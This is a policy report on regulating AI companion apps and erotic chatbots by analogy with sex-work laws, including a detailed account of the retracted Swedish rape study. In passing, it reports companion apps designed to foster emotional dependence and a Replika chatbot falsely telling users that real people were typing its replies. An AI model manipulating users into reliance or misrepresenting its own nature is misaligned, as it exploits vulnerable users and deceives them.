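# Regulating AI companions and erotic chatbots: what the evidence on sex work laws can and cannot show

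## What is sold as AI intimacy, and how do countries regulate sex work?

An AI companion is a chatbot or avatar that people design or use for a continuing personal relationship, whether friendly, romantic or sexual. An erotic chatbot is an AI service that produces sexual conversation, role-play or images. Governments have begun to write rules for both, with little evidence about how such rules work. They have far more experience regulating sex work, the exchange of sexual services for money between adults. States have banned it, licensed it, punished only its buyers, or applied the same laws to it as to any other job, and researchers have studied the results for decades. Each of these approaches has a rough counterpart for AI. It is uncertain how far the findings on sex work apply to AI, because software provides AI intimacy and the person at risk is mostly the customer.

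### The products

One kind of product is the dedicated companion app, which a provider (the company that offers the service to the public) builds and advertises for a relationship. Replika is an early and popular example. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examines Replika and four rival apps, from the first screen to the cancellation of a paid subscription. A new Replika user answers a long questionnaire about their wishes and mental health, then designs a single companion, which appears as an animated figure in a room the user can decorate. The app also shows a "diary" of what the companion supposedly did while the user was away. Nomi, another of the five, has no games or shops but offers voice calls, image generation and group chats with several characters.

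On a character platform, users make characters for one another. The best-known is Character.AI, which has more than 20 million monthly users, according to a count cited in *Privacy in Human-AI Romantic Relationships* (2026). In *Caught in a Mafia Romance*, Kieserman and Andreou (2026) studied the platform and what its users write on Reddit. They found demand for intimate role-play in which a young, masculine character holds power over the user. Some users complained that there was too much sexual content, and others that there was too little.

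Some apps exist mainly for erotic role-play. Other products include sexual content as a feature, sometimes for an extra charge. Eom, Renner and Chinn (2026) note in *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* that xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, has worked on companions for sexually explicit conversation, and that OpenAI has considered letting verified users generate adult material in ChatGPT. "Erotic chatbot" therefore describes what a service does, and the same app may be an erotic chatbot for one user and not for another.

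People also use general assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude for companionship, although their makers did not build them for it. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) put ChatGPT's share of use in a Reddit community of people with AI partners at 36.7%, compared with 2.6% for Character.AI and 1.6% for Replika. That community is self-selected, but a survey of British teenagers points the same way. McStay (2026), in *Intimate Functionality*, reports that 78% of 1,009 teenage users of AI companions said they used ChatGPT. Only about 5% gave romance or sex as a reason.

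These categories overlap. *Privacy in Human-AI Romantic Relationships* sorts the 14 services its interviewees used into five general assistants, six companion apps and three role-play platforms, but warns that the boundaries are blurred. People also practise languages on Character.AI. Google's assistant Gemini, however, blocked most attempts at role-play when the study examined it in the summer of 2025. The overlap makes it hard to draft a law. One limited to products marketed as companions will miss most of the use that McStay describes, but extending it to every chatbot in which someone confides will bring in nearly all of them.

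Counts of users depend on where one draws the same line. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 for the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, and found that about half used chatbots. Pew's chart from that survey, *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026), gives 10% for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship. The 4% is probably the best single figure for the United States, because it covers only companionship. Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026) gives a much larger figure, 27% of adult internet users, but it counts anyone who has significant social or emotional interactions with a chatbot, including people who ask one for advice on important life issues.

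### How providers earn money

Providers of dedicated apps rely heavily on subscriptions. Eom and colleagues describe how Replika and Kindroid sell tiers that add better memory, unlimited messages and sexual content. Memory is important to companionship because it lets the app recall earlier conversations. Character.AI is free to use but charges for memory, faster replies, newer models and ad-free use.

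All five apps in the audit by Rauh and colleagues also took smaller payments through a virtual currency, which users can spend on items for the character or on more and better AI-generated content. Linky, one of the five, has a game in which users spend this currency to draw cards at random. HiWaifu, an app built around anime characters, also plays a full-screen video ad every time the user opens a chat.

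Eom and colleagues argue that these companies sell continuity. Users pay to keep a relationship going, so their reliance on it is a source of income. This argument rests on the business model and doesn't show how many users become dependent. It also applies less well to a company whose assistant is mainly a tool for work and search. Such a company earns money whether or not users grow attached to the assistant, and may change it for reasons unrelated to those who do.

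### Four ways to regulate sex work

Neither "sex work" nor "prostitution" is a neutral term. *The European Model* (Braun, Calindi and colleagues, 2025), a policy paper in favour of decriminalisation, uses "sex work" because the term stresses the agency and labour rights of the person providing the service. Opponents of the trade prefer "prostitution", and many of them object to more than the tone of "sex work". According to *A Study on the Possible Effects of the Implementation of the Nordic Model in India* (2020), the Swedish law rests on the view that prostitution is an act of gender violence, rather than labour or a sign of women's immorality. Anyone who holds that view will think that calling it work concedes the argument.

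Full criminalisation, the regime in most of the United States, makes it an offence to sell, buy or organise sex work. In *The Economics of Sex Markets*, Cunningham and Shah give two motives for it: the social ills that people attribute to the trade, and the belief that selling sex is wrong in itself. They add that police generally arrest the women who sell sex and not the men who buy it.

Client criminalisation, often called the Nordic model, makes it an offence to buy sex but not to sell it. Profiting from someone else's sale is also an offence, which can include renting out the premises. Sweden was the first country to adopt this model, in 1999. Its supporters want to reduce demand, and they regard sellers as victims whom the state should help to leave the trade. Braun and colleagues note that in 2025 Sweden extended the offence to purchases on OnlyFans, a site where performers sell sexual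 content to subscribers. The model therefore already covers some intimacy sold entirely online, though a person still provides it.

Licensing, also known as legalisation, makes sex work lawful for people or premises with a permit. In Nevada's rural counties, a brothel needs a licence from the county or city. According to Cunningham and Shah, many counties cap the number of licences, owners cannot transfer them, and officials may revoke one for any cause "harmful to the health, safety and welfare of the general public". Condoms are compulsory, and workers must be tested weekly for several infections and monthly for HIV. Sex work remains illegal in Las Vegas and Reno. Ecuador licenses the person instead, requiring a woman who sells sex indoors to hold a certificate that she is free of infection. The label also covers looser and stricter systems. Braun and colleagues call the whole group "restrictive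 regulation" and count it as the most widely used model in Europe. Their examples range from zoning rules to laws that treat a flat shared by two sex workers as a brothel.

Decriminalisation, which is easy to confuse with legalisation, removes the offences specific to sex work. Nobody needs a special permit to sell sex, and ordinary labour, health and criminal law apply. New Zealand did this with its Prostitution Reform Act of 2003. Supporters expect sex workers to be safer and healthier, and to face less stigma, once they no longer fear prosecution. Belgium is the only EU member with this regime. Wilp (2026), in *Die Zukunft der Sexarbeit*, calls its 2024 labour-law framework pioneering, but observes that European politics is moving the other way, citing a 2023 European Parliament resolution and a 2024 European Court of Human Rights ruling on France's law penalising clients.

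Trafficking, the recruitment of people by force or deception in order to exploit them, is a separate crime whichever regime a country picks.

### The nearest rules for AI

| Sex work regime | Example | Who commits an offence | Who needs a permit | Nearest rule for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full criminalisation | Most of the United States | Seller, buyer and organiser | No permit exists | Ban on the service |
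| Client criminalisation (Nordic model) | Sweden | Buyer, and anyone who profits from another's sale | No permit exists | Penalties on the provider alone |
| Licensing (legalisation) | Nevada | Anyone who trades outside the permit system | The brothel (in Ecuador, the sex worker) | Licence before launch |
| Decriminalisation | New Zealand | Nobody, for the trade as such | Nobody, to sell sex | General consumer and product law |

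A ban would make it illegal to offer the service at all. A government could also block foreign apps and, under the strictest version, punish users. Existing proposals are narrower. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) mentions a US bill that would ban AI companions for minors, and McStay describes a British plan to bar under-18s from "romantic companion" chatbots.

With penalties on the provider alone, the user commits no offence whatever they do, and fines or damages fall on the company when it offers a forbidden feature or when its product injures someone. The match with the Nordic model is one of structure, and the roles are reversed. Sweden punishes the customer because its law treats the seller as the exploited party. With an AI companion there is no human seller to protect, and the customer takes that place. What the two rules share is the idea that the law should spare the party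 at risk and punish the one who profits or exploits. (A ban that a government enforces only through fines on companies comes close to this option, so the line between the two is not perfectly sharp.)

A licensing law would require a provider to get a regulator's permission before releasing its product to the public. The regulator could attach conditions, carry out inspections, and later withdraw permission, much as a Nevada county can with a brothel. Legislators would have to decide whether to license the company, the app, or the underlying language model. None of these is an obvious fit for a general assistant that some people treat as a partner.

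General consumer and product law is roughly all that governs many AI companion providers today. New Zealand had to repeal criminal offences to regulate sex work this way, whereas AI companies started under such law. Eom and colleagues write that regulators often treat companion platforms as "general wellness apps", a class that attracts little oversight. Britain's Online Safety Act covers AI companions when they let users share content, as the Bennett School (2025) at Cambridge points out. According to *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, it is uncertain how tort law, the law of compensation for civil wrongs, applies to them. A few places, including California and New York, have already added their own rules.

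### What the options have to deal with

Any of these rules should be judged first by its effect on harm to users. Eom and colleagues distinguish ordinary irritation with a product from a risk of harm, such as a user's growing dependency, and from harm that has already happened, such as the distress of someone whose companion the company has removed. A rule may reduce one of these and increase another. For example, a ban could prevent dependency but distress users who lose their companions.

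Access by minors needs separate treatment because a rule that suits adults may not suit a thirteen-year-old. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, of whom 33% had used AI as a companion. Keeping minors out depends on age assurance, meaning any method of establishing a user's age, from checking documents to estimating age from a face or behaviour. These checks also affect adults who have to pass them.

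Emotional dependence is reliance on an AI companion that the user finds hard to reduce and that crowds out other parts of life. It can arise without anyone intending it, but it becomes exploitation when a provider designs the product to produce or profit from that reliance. For example, Replika shows the user's companion in the background of the screen that sells subscriptions. Linky, Paradot and Replika track the user's "relationship" with a character in levels, and higher levels unlock features such as more "intimacy".

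Displacement is the movement of buyers or sellers to another place, service or method when the authorities enforce a rule. A user who loses a companion app might turn to a general assistant or a foreign website. A few users already run a model on their own computer, where regulators have no provider to fine or licence to revoke. If enough people move, they create a two-tier market, in which a licensed part follows the rules and an unlicensed part operates outside them.

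## What carries over from sex work when the seller is software?

Researchers judge sex work laws mostly by what happens to the people who sell sex. They compare how often clients attack workers under different laws, whether infections spread, and whether workers who are robbed dare to call the police. An AI companion can't catch an infection or be injured by a client. So a rise or fall in assaults on sex workers after decriminalisation would not be a reason to ban or permit erotic chatbots.

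The same research also records how buyers, sellers and websites respond when a law changes. Some move or hide, some shut down, and some pay for a permit. Those responses depend on money, legal risk and how easy it is to go elsewhere, which software companies and their customers also have to consider.

### The missing worker

Danaher, Earp and Sandberg, in *Should we campaign against sex robots?*, point out that the difference between a robot and a sex worker weakens one argument for a ban and one argument against it. A robot is not a person, so a user cannot wrong it. A ban cannot hurt it either, whereas a ban on sex work can do real damage to the people who make their living from it.

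When the seller is software, each camp in the sex work debate loses a good argument. Opponents of prohibition say that it leaves sellers worse off, and Danaher and colleagues set out the economic part of that claim. A ban might help a woman who is being forced to sell sex, but if her problem is poverty, it removes one of several ways she could relieve it and leaves her just as poor. Software cannot be poor, so this argument does not apply to it. Supporters of the Nordic model want the state to help sellers leave the trade, and a language model does not need that help.

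The argument about options can, however, apply to the customer. A lonely person who talks to a companion every evening may have picked the best option they had, and a ban would remove the companion without relieving the loneliness. The strength of this argument depends on whether the companion relieves or prolongs the loneliness. Muldoon and Parke (2025), in *Cruel companionship*, argue that providers use emotionally manipulative design to turn intimacy into a commodity, and that users can form deep attachments as a result. If they are right, some customers are under pressure to buy, so their choice is not comparable to a free choice among options. Studies of sex work laws are little help here because they rarely examine how buying sex affects the buyer.

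### A three-step test

Using a finding from sex work research requires stating it exactly, identifying the mechanism that produced it, and checking whether the market for AI intimacy has that mechanism. People tend to skip identifying the mechanism.

Findings from a single study may differ in whether they carry over to AI companions. In 2018 the US Congress passed FOSTA and SESTA, two bills against online sex trafficking, and within two weeks two large sites for sex advertisements had closed. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, summarise what Zeng and colleagues found in 2022 about the aftermath. The closures had no apparent effect on prostitution arrests or violence against women, but within months offshore sites had significantly more advertisements and visitors. The result on violence concerns people who meet in person,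 so it is not evidence about chatbots. The move offshore happened because demand persisted and foreign sites were easy to reach and outside American jurisdiction. These conditions also hold for AI companions, perhaps more fully, because a foreign app can serve anyone with an internet connection, while a sex worker who advertises on a foreign site still has to find clients nearby.

| Finding from sex work | Mechanism | Does the AI market have it? |
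|---|---|---|
| Infection rates among workers vary with the law | Physical contact, condom use and access to clinics | No |
| Advertising moved offshore after two large sites closed | Demand persists, and foreign sites are easy to reach | Yes, though a user may lose a particular companion by moving |
| Sex workers report less abuse where their work is a crime | The victim risks prosecution | Only if the law punishes users, although shame may also keep them quiet |
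| Some sellers stay outside a licensing system | A permit costs them more than it is worth | Partly: small or foreign providers may stay out, but large ones have more to lose |

Users have many alternatives. Rauh and colleagues cite a count of 16 active companion apps in 2022 and 337 in July 2025. Brigham, Qin and Kohno (2026), in *Examining Risks in the AI Companion Application Ecosystem*, identified 489 in Apple's and Google's app stores. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) reports that as the most popular platforms became stricter, users they had banned looked for looser ones. Some ended up on small fringe sites, a few of which court young users with characters built around incest, coercion or self-harm. The Bureau's work is journalism and doesn't establish what share of users moved, but it does show that stricter rules can push some users in this market to looser platforms.

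Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro's own study comes closer to a measurement, though its subject is sexual deepfakes, fake explicit images of real people who have not consented to them. On 28 April 2025 the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a federal crime to publish such images. A week later MrDeepfakes, a large deepfake site, closed. The study compared the deepfake section of each of three other sites with a weighted mix of the same site's other pornographic sections. The mix had followed a similar path to the deepfake section before the vote. On one forum, the deepfake section gained about 737 more posts a week than predicted from the comparison. A request board on 4chan gained about 3,300 more a week than predicted. On the third site, posts tagged "AI-generated" rose by about 103 a week, while two related categories showed no significant change.

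Displacement can't explain all of this. MrDeepfakes averaged roughly 134 posts a week (48,734 over about seven years), so the forum's gain alone was several times the closed site's average. The forum's rise also began in mid-March, before the House voted, when websites faced a deadline under Britain's Online Safety Act. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found no evidence that the three sites were taking images down. Their result is therefore a reason for caution about closing one site while the others keep operating, but it doesn't show what steady enforcement against all of them would do.

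Another difference is that someone looking for a deepfake may not care which site supplies it, while a companion user may care a great deal, since a new app will not remember the old conversations. That probably makes companion users slower to switch apps, and more upset when they have to.

The licensing finding carries over less well. A woman who sells sex on her own compares the cost of a permit with her earnings, and may decide to work without one. A provider can spread the cost of lawyers and audits across millions of users, and it needs app stores and card companies to keep dealing with it. The fringe sites in the Bureau's report look much more like the lone seller. Cutting off payments may not stop them. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro cite earlier research in which sites that lost mainstream payment or advertising services switched to cryptocurrency or fringe advertising networks.

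Danaher and colleagues note that where sex work is a crime, workers may not report what happens to them because they fear the legal consequences. Most proposals for AI would not make the adult user an offender, and this finding is a reason to keep it that way. A government could still end up prosecuting users. British prosecutors who wanted to stop the trade in childlike sex dolls charged the people who imported them, under an 1876 customs law. Danaher (2019), in *Regulating Child Sex Robots*, presumes that they targeted buyers because the makers and distributors were abroad. A regulator who can't reach a foreign chatbot company will be tempted to do the same. Teenagers who have lied to get past an age check also have a reason not to report what happened next.

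### The argument over sex robots

Academics and campaigners had a similar debate a decade ago about sex robots, which hardly existed then. In September 2015 the robot ethicist Kathleen Richardson proposed a campaign against them in *The Asymmetrical ‘Relationship’*. She criticized David Levy for using prostitution as a model for sex between people and robots. Richardson argues that in prostitution only the buyer counts as a person with wishes and feelings, and he treats the seller as a thing. She thinks designers who copy that relationship into a machine reinforce it, because people build their ideas about gender and power into what they make. Her argument doesn't require robots to feel anything, because she expects the harm to fall on women.

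Campaigners for the Nordic model took up the idea. Nordic Model Now! interviewed Richardson in *What the idea of “sex robots” tells us about prostitution* (2017), and *The threat ‘porn tech’ poses to our shared humanity* (2026), by the group's policy adviser, Esther, extends the argument to AI girlfriends. Esther, a survivor of prostitution and pornography, says that men pay prostituted women not to say no, and that developers build AI girlfriends to please in the same way. She recalls buyers who tried out violent acts on her so that they could press their partners to accept the same acts, and she expects sex robots to serve a similar purpose. Her testimony is good evidence of what some buyers do, but it doesn't show that a chatbot turns other men into such buyers.

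To show that these products change users' behavior toward women, a study would have to follow new users over time alongside similar people who don't use them, and compare how the two groups treat partners and other women. A stronger study could randomly assign volunteers to a companion that sometimes refuses or one that never does. A survey showing that heavy users think worse of women would not be enough, because men who already think that way may be the most likely to download the app. The theory also has to account for the demand that Kieserman and Andreou found for dominant male characters, which is nearly the reverse of Richardson's picture of a buyer who treats the seller as a thing.

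Levy suggested that robots might reduce prostitution. Richardson replies that dolls and vibrators have not done so, and that the share of men who reported ever paying for sex rose from 5.6% in 1990 to 8.8% in 2000, as the internet grew. These figures can't show whether robots would reduce prostitution, because purchases might have risen further without the substitutes, and many other things changed in those ten years.

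Danaher and colleagues wrote the fullest reply. They complain that the campaign never made clear whether it wanted a ban or only better design, although a ban needs far stronger evidence. They also think that Richardson's picture of sex work is one-sided, and cite research in which only a minority of clients are violent and regular clients often respect the worker. They argue that even if she were right about prostitution, regulators could deal with the worst features of robots one at a time. One robot's advertised settings included "Frigid Farah", a personality that showed reluctance when the user touched it. A regulator could forbid that setting and require signals of consent instead. The proposal is sensible, but it assumes that a consent signal from a machine improves how its owner treats people, which also needs testing. For chatbots, it would also help to know how many users leave for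 an app without the rule.

Danaher's later paper sorts the choices along a scale. The state can encourage a technology with tax breaks or other incentives, leave it alone, permit it cautiously as an experiment, discourage it as many countries discourage smoking, or effectively ban it. The state must also decide whether to act against users, makers or intermediaries, which for AI companions would include app stores, payment companies and web hosts. Danaher developed the scheme for child sex robots, where he recommends the utmost caution, but in earlier work he favoured experiment over early bans when the effects of a technology are uncertain. His scheme is useful because it separates how strict a rule should be from whom it should bind, which people often treat as one question.

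Jeannie Suk Gersen's *Sex Lex Machina* answers the second of these by arguing that lawmakers should concentrate on designers and manufacturers and leave purchasers and users alone. Writing in 2019, she said nobody yet knew whether living with robots would make people treat one another better or worse. She also thought that rules about how a robot talks and acts would raise free speech concerns in the United States, because such behavior is almost certainly expression. The Supreme Court struck down a ban on computer-generated child pornography made without real children, partly because the causal link to actual abuse was "contingent and indirect". The problem is probably greater for chatbots, whose output is mostly words. A legislature that wants to restrict what companions say to adults should expect courts to ask for the kind of causal evidence that Richardson did not have.

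In 2018 Houston's city council stopped a planned "robot brothel" by banning sexual contact with human-like devices on commercial premises. Police in Turin closed a sex doll brothel after two weeks, on public health grounds that the legal scholar Carlotta Rigotti considers a pretext for moral disapproval. Rigotti, interviewed in *Why smart sex robots are far from harmless* (Bongers, 2025), shares many of Richardson's fears but opposes a general ban, which she thinks no one would enforce. She would make simulated rape impossible and push developers towards less stereotyped designs. In Goldsmiths' *In defence of sex machines*, Kate Devlin also opposes a ban while sharing some of Richardson's misgivings.

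Brown (2025), in *Sex Robots Are Here… and It's OK*, defends the products with fewer reservations. She supposes most adults who talk dirty to a chatbot are enjoying a harmless fantasy, much like callers to a phone sex line. She expects only a small minority to prefer software to a human partner, since she thinks most people want at least the illusion that desire is mutual, and she would leave that minority alone. She may well be right about most users, but she offers no data, and an average could hide the people who matter most for regulation. Testing her claim would require a representative sample with enough heavy users to show how they fare.

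Chatbots differ from the sex robots of 2015 in ways that change the argument. A sex robot costs around ten thousand euros, according to Rigotti, while many companion apps are free to try, so any effect on users would reach far more people. The earlier debate also treated the user mainly as a possible danger to others. Lawmakers now worry at least as much about harm to the user, on which Richardson's paper offers almost nothing.

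### The people still in the trade

People still work in commercial intimacy, even with software. What researchers know about stigma, reporting and working conditions applies to these workers directly, without an analogy.

Some of these people never agreed to take part. Indicator's *AI companion apps are a nonconsensual nightmare* describes how Brigham and colleagues examined 30 of the apps closely. Fourteen let users upload a picture of a real person as the basis for a companion, three accepted a voice recording, and nine could generate explicit images. The researchers also found almost 150 advertisements on Meta's platforms for avatars that resemble "someone you know" or "someone you shouldn't". Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026), in *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, studied 14 months of paid requests on Civitai, a platform for AI-generated content, and found users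 commissioning explicit deepfakes even though the platform's policies prohibit them.

Performers are especially exposed because their pictures are already online and they earn their living from them. Fairwork (2025), which assesses working conditions on platforms, found that other sites stole and reposted sex workers' content and that the platforms gave them little help in getting it removed. AlgorithmWatch's *Click, Strip, Repeat* describes similar abuse involving AI. Laura, a British sex worker, found a fake picture of herself kissing a celebrity, and the police told her they could do little because it was AI-generated. Websites often ask for identifying information before they take an image down, and a sex worker may not be able to give it safely. Kelly, a refugee in Turkey who had sold sex for a time, received fake nudes from an acquaintance who threatened to go to the authorities. The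 reporting problem from the table applies directly here, since the blackmailer could use the law as a threat. The investigation rests on a small number of accounts, and its author also works for a sex workers' rights organisation, so it shows what can happen but not how often.

Other people are paid to write the messages. Asia (2025), in *The Emotional Labor Behind AI Intimacy*, describes doing this from a single room in Nairobi for five US cents a message. He played three to five invented characters at once, men and women, and took over conversations from colleagues without letting the customer notice. He could not refuse or skip a conversation, however much it disgusted him, and a non-disclosure agreement kept him from telling his wife what he did. He also interviewed seven colleagues. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2023), working with VICE World News, had sent a 37-year-old male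 reporter undercover to do similar work, and his first task was to answer as "Julie", aged 26. In 2026 the BBC's Chris Vallance, in *‘Icky and heartbreaking’*, interviewed a woman in the Philippines who earned less than two dollars an hour pretending to be OnlyFans models in chats with their subscribers.

It is less clear how many such workers are behind products that providers sell as AI. Asia writes in his preface that he impersonated and trained AI companions, but later presents this as a suspicion that the company never confirmed. Customers' suspicions are no better evidence. *AI-induced sexual harassment* (2025) reports that some Replika reviewers were convinced that real people were typing the replies, in one case because the chatbot's messages had included that claim. The study attributes such messages to hallucination, the tendency of language models to produce fluent but false text.

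People who pay to talk to a human performer can also be deceived. In *AI bots talk dirty so OnlyFans stars don't have to*, Marshall, Szep and So report for Reuters that some agencies managing OnlyFans performers now use AI to exchange sexual messages with subscribers, and so need fewer human chatters or none. A subscriber who thinks he is writing to a performer may be writing to a stranger in Manila or to a program. Any duty to disclose would have to cover both. If a law regulated only the program, the operator could avoid it cheaply by hiring people at five cents a message.

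Whether AI takes income from sex workers is the least certain point. The workers AlgorithmWatch interviewed had all lost income because they had become afraid to advertise, not because clients had switched to chatbots. Brown doubts that sex workers will lose their jobs, arguing that the most successful online performers sell a sense of being real. That is plausible for performers but much less so for the chatters who message customers for them, whose work some agencies have already begun to automate. Stardust and Hester (2021) observed that media coverage focused on robots replacing sex workers, while sex workers were warning about data extraction, financial discrimination and surveillance.

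To find out whether AI services reduce sex workers' earnings, researchers would need earnings records from before and after these services became common. The records would have to separate text chat, video and in-person work, because software competes most directly with text chat. A fall in earnings would count against Richardson's claim that artificial substitutes do nothing to reduce the buying of sex.

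## How reliable are studies of sex work laws?

Some of the best-known findings about sex work laws did not hold up when checked. Two papers on Sweden's ban on buying sex have been retracted. Two larger studies, one of rape in Europe and one of human trafficking worldwide, face unresolved objections. Studies that compare a place that changed its law with similar places that did not are more reliable, but there are few of them.

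### Sweden's ban and the claim about rape

In March 2024 the economist Riccardo Ciacci published a paper in the Journal of Population Economics about Sweden's 1999 ban on buying sex. He concluded that the ban had increased rape by 44 to 62%, because some men turned to rape when paying for sex became riskier. The result spread on social media. Other economists began to check it within days, according to Retraction Watch's *Sex pay ban paper earns a retraction after a long and winding road*.

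Ciacci used monthly police figures for Sweden's 21 regions from 1997 to 2014. His main method, regression discontinuity in time, measures any sudden jump at the date of a reform. If reported rapes follow a smooth path until January 1999 and then jump, the size of the jump is the estimated effect of the ban. This works only if nothing else that affects the figures changes at the same time.

Researchers add control variables to such a calculation to remove other influences. Ciacci added one for each month of the year, which makes sense because crime varies with the seasons. He also added one for each calendar year, which made the ban's effect impossible to estimate. The ban began on 1 January 1999, so it was in force throughout every year from 1999 on and not at all in 1997 or 1998. The controls for each year therefore absorb any effect of the ban.

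In this situation, most statistical commands drop the ban from the calculation. The one Ciacci used instead dropped two of the controls, those for December and for 2001. Adema, Folke and Rickne found in *Re-analysis of Ciacci, R. (2024)* that the resulting number mainly measured the ordinary difference between December, when few people report rapes, and January. That difference was about 0.10 on a logarithmic scale. The ban variable should go from 0 to 1 when the ban starts, but after accounting for the remaining controls, it differed by only about 0.2 between the two months. Dividing 0.10 by 0.2 gives 0.5, close to the published estimate of 0.555.

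Adema and colleagues downloaded the police figures themselves and got an estimate of 0.557, which on the paper's reading means 56% more rapes. Without the year controls, the estimate was 0.001. With all the controls included, it fell from 0.557 to 0.124 when they listed the months before the years in the command, a change that should make no difference. Probably the clearest sign of the problem came when they pretended that the ban had started in January 1998, 2000, 2001 or 2002. Most of these false dates gave an effect about as large as the real date did.

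The paper used four other methods, three of which depended on fines for buying sex. In a later presentation, *Does banning the purchase of sex increase cases of rape?*, Adema, Folke and Rickne report that Ciacci used police reports of the offence in place of fines. There were 94 reports in 1999 but only 10 fines. So few fines make it hard to believe that fear of punishment increased rape by half, though a ban may deter some buyers even if the police rarely fine anyone. One method also used each region's distance from an airport, but Ciacci's coding left out five of Sweden's six largest airports.

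The journal asked three experts to judge the dispute. One was Scott Cunningham, whose own work on Rhode Island links more legal sex work to less rape, so he had no obvious reason to want Ciacci's result to fail. In their report, *Report of the Ad-hoc Scientific Committee on Ciacci* (Flores-Lagunes, 2024), the experts found no misconduct, but they did find a "fundamental error" that Ciacci and the journal's reviewers had probably not noticed. They thought the seasonal gap was weaker than the critics suggested, but agreed that the main result did not seem to hold up under sensible changes to the method. They were "saddened" by how the critics had treated Ciacci on social media and in emails.

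The journal let Ciacci redo the analysis. In his second paper, published in March 2025, he concluded that the result was not robust, meaning that it appeared with some choices of method but not others. In June 2025 the journal retracted the first paper, saying that its results and conclusions were incorrect and unsupported by the data.

In emails to the publisher, Ciacci (2025) argued that the journal had already considered and rejected a retraction, and had reopened the case only because of a renewed online campaign. He also said that his new estimates were still large and positive, so they could not refute the old ones. The publisher denies that social media played any part. The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals, found that the journal had followed due process. Ciacci's university cleared him of misconduct but found serious errors in his methods. He says that he missed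 out on a promotion because of the retraction.

He is partly right about the statistics. A result that is not robust may still be true, and calling it "incorrect" goes further than the re-analysis did. But he had claimed a specific, very large increase in rape, and his data do not support it. Sweden's ban may have increased rape a little, reduced it or had no effect, and the retracted paper does not help determine which.

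Ciacci (2025), in *Re-Analysis of Adema et al. (2025a)*, maintains that coding mistakes did not produce his large estimates. Adema, Folke and Rickne (2025), in *Still no reform effect, just overfitted control functions and inflated precision*, reply that the estimates come from curves that fit the data too closely. This method fits one curve to the months before the reform and another to the months after it. If the curves are too flexible, they follow random ups and downs near the reform date, which can create a gap between them even if there was no real jump.

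Adema, Folke and Rickne (2026) then re-analysed both of Ciacci's papers in a peer-reviewed article, *No Evidence that Banning the Purchase of Sex Increases Rape*, and found no evidence that the ban increased rape. In a comment under Retraction Watch's article, Folke explains that the season controls in the second paper again overlap with the ban. Correcting them halves the estimates and leaves them statistically insignificant. Ciacci answers that the mistake is a typo in the paper's description of the seasons and isn't in the code. He also quotes the critics' appendix, where they grant that a correct version of the method can produce large and significant estimates. But according to the critics' presentation, the version of the second paper's method that gives a large effect in January 1999 also gives large effects at many other dates, which makes the January 1999 estimate weaker evidence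 that the ban increased rape.

Perrotta Berlin, Immordino and colleagues had already withdrawn their 2019 working paper on Sweden, on 27 June 2023, because an accidental coding error had made its results impossible to replicate (*Retraction of: "Prostitution and Violence"*, 2023). The two withdrawals remove evidence that the Nordic model is unsafe, but they don't show that it is safe.

### Why a single national reform gives fragile estimates

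Even without a coding error, Ciacci would have had a hard problem. An example shows why. All the numbers in it are invented.

A hypothetical country bans the purchase of sex on 1 January of year 4. Its police record 1,080 rapes in year 1, 1,140 in year 2, 1,200 in year 3 and 1,260 in year 4. They record 80 in December of year 3 and 100 in January of year 4. The previous winter, they recorded 76 in December and 95 in January. In a neighbouring country with no ban, police record 2,000 rapes in year 3 and 2,200 in year 4.

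| Comparison | Invented figures | Apparent effect of the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Last month before the ban with first month after | 80 to 100 | +25% |
| The same, minus the rise one winter earlier | 25% minus 25% | None |
| Year before with year after | 1,200 to 1,260 | +5% |
| Year after with the existing trend | 1,260 expected, 1,260 recorded | None |
| Change here with change in the neighbouring country | +5% against +10% | −5 percentage points |

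The arithmetic is right in every row, and a careful researcher could defend several of the rows. But if parliament also widened the legal definition of rape in year 4, and this added 60 reports, the total without the new definition would have been 1,200. That is 60 below the trend, so the ban might have prevented rapes. The country's yearly totals alone can't show whether it did.

More observations don't solve this. The main sample in the Swedish re-analysis had 1,113, one for each region in each month, but the ban reached all 21 regions on the same day, so there was only one reform to learn from. Adema and colleagues point out that Ciacci's calculation treated the observations as far more independent than they were, which made the estimate look more precise than it was. Flores-Lagunes and the other experts suggested measuring the jump from 1997 to 1998 and subtracting it from the jump at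 the real date, as in the second row of the table. They conceded that the data might contain too few months before the ban to do this well.

A government that restricts AI companions nationwide on a single day will have the same trouble learning whether the restriction worked. Rules that American states adopt at different times will be easier to judge if someone measures the harm the same way in every state, starting before the rules take effect.

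### Comparing rape across Europe

In *Do Prostitution Laws Affect Rape Rates?*, Gao and Petrova (2022) studied 31 European countries from 1990 to 2017, several of which changed their laws at different times. They used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in rape rates in countries that reformed with the change over the same years in countries that did not, so a trend common to all of Europe cancels out. They found that liberal laws reduced rape and that bans increased it by a larger amount. In a research brief, they add that the laws had no effect on homicide, burglary or robbery, which makes it less likely that a general change in crime explains the result.

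Campaigners for legal prostitution welcomed the study, and supporters of the Nordic model attacked it. Esther (2023), in *Do prostitution laws in Europe affect the incidence of rape?*, objected to the premise that paid sex is a substitute for rape. The most damaging criticism came from an anonymous data scientist, who compared the study's data with official figures and described the differences in emails that Retraction Watch published.

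For Sweden, the dataset had 14 rapes per 100,000 people in 1998, 14 in 1999 and 25 in 2000, a jump of 79% just after the ban. The official Swedish figures for those years are 22, 24 and 23. For Spain, which liberalised its law in the 1990s, some values were around 4, while the United Nations figures were about 14. Both discrepancies favour the published result, since they make a ban look worse and a liberal law look better. The dataset also had no rape figures for Britain from 2009 or for Germany in 2016 and 2017, when recorded rates there were rising.

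In *Reply to the anonymous reader's comments*, Gao and Petrova (2023) explain that they filled gaps in the European Union's statistics from UN and national sources, and that the EU's statistical office keeps revising its figures. They don't explain why their Swedish numbers differ from Sweden's own. But they repeated the main analysis without Sweden, Spain, Britain and Germany, and they consider the result largely unchanged.

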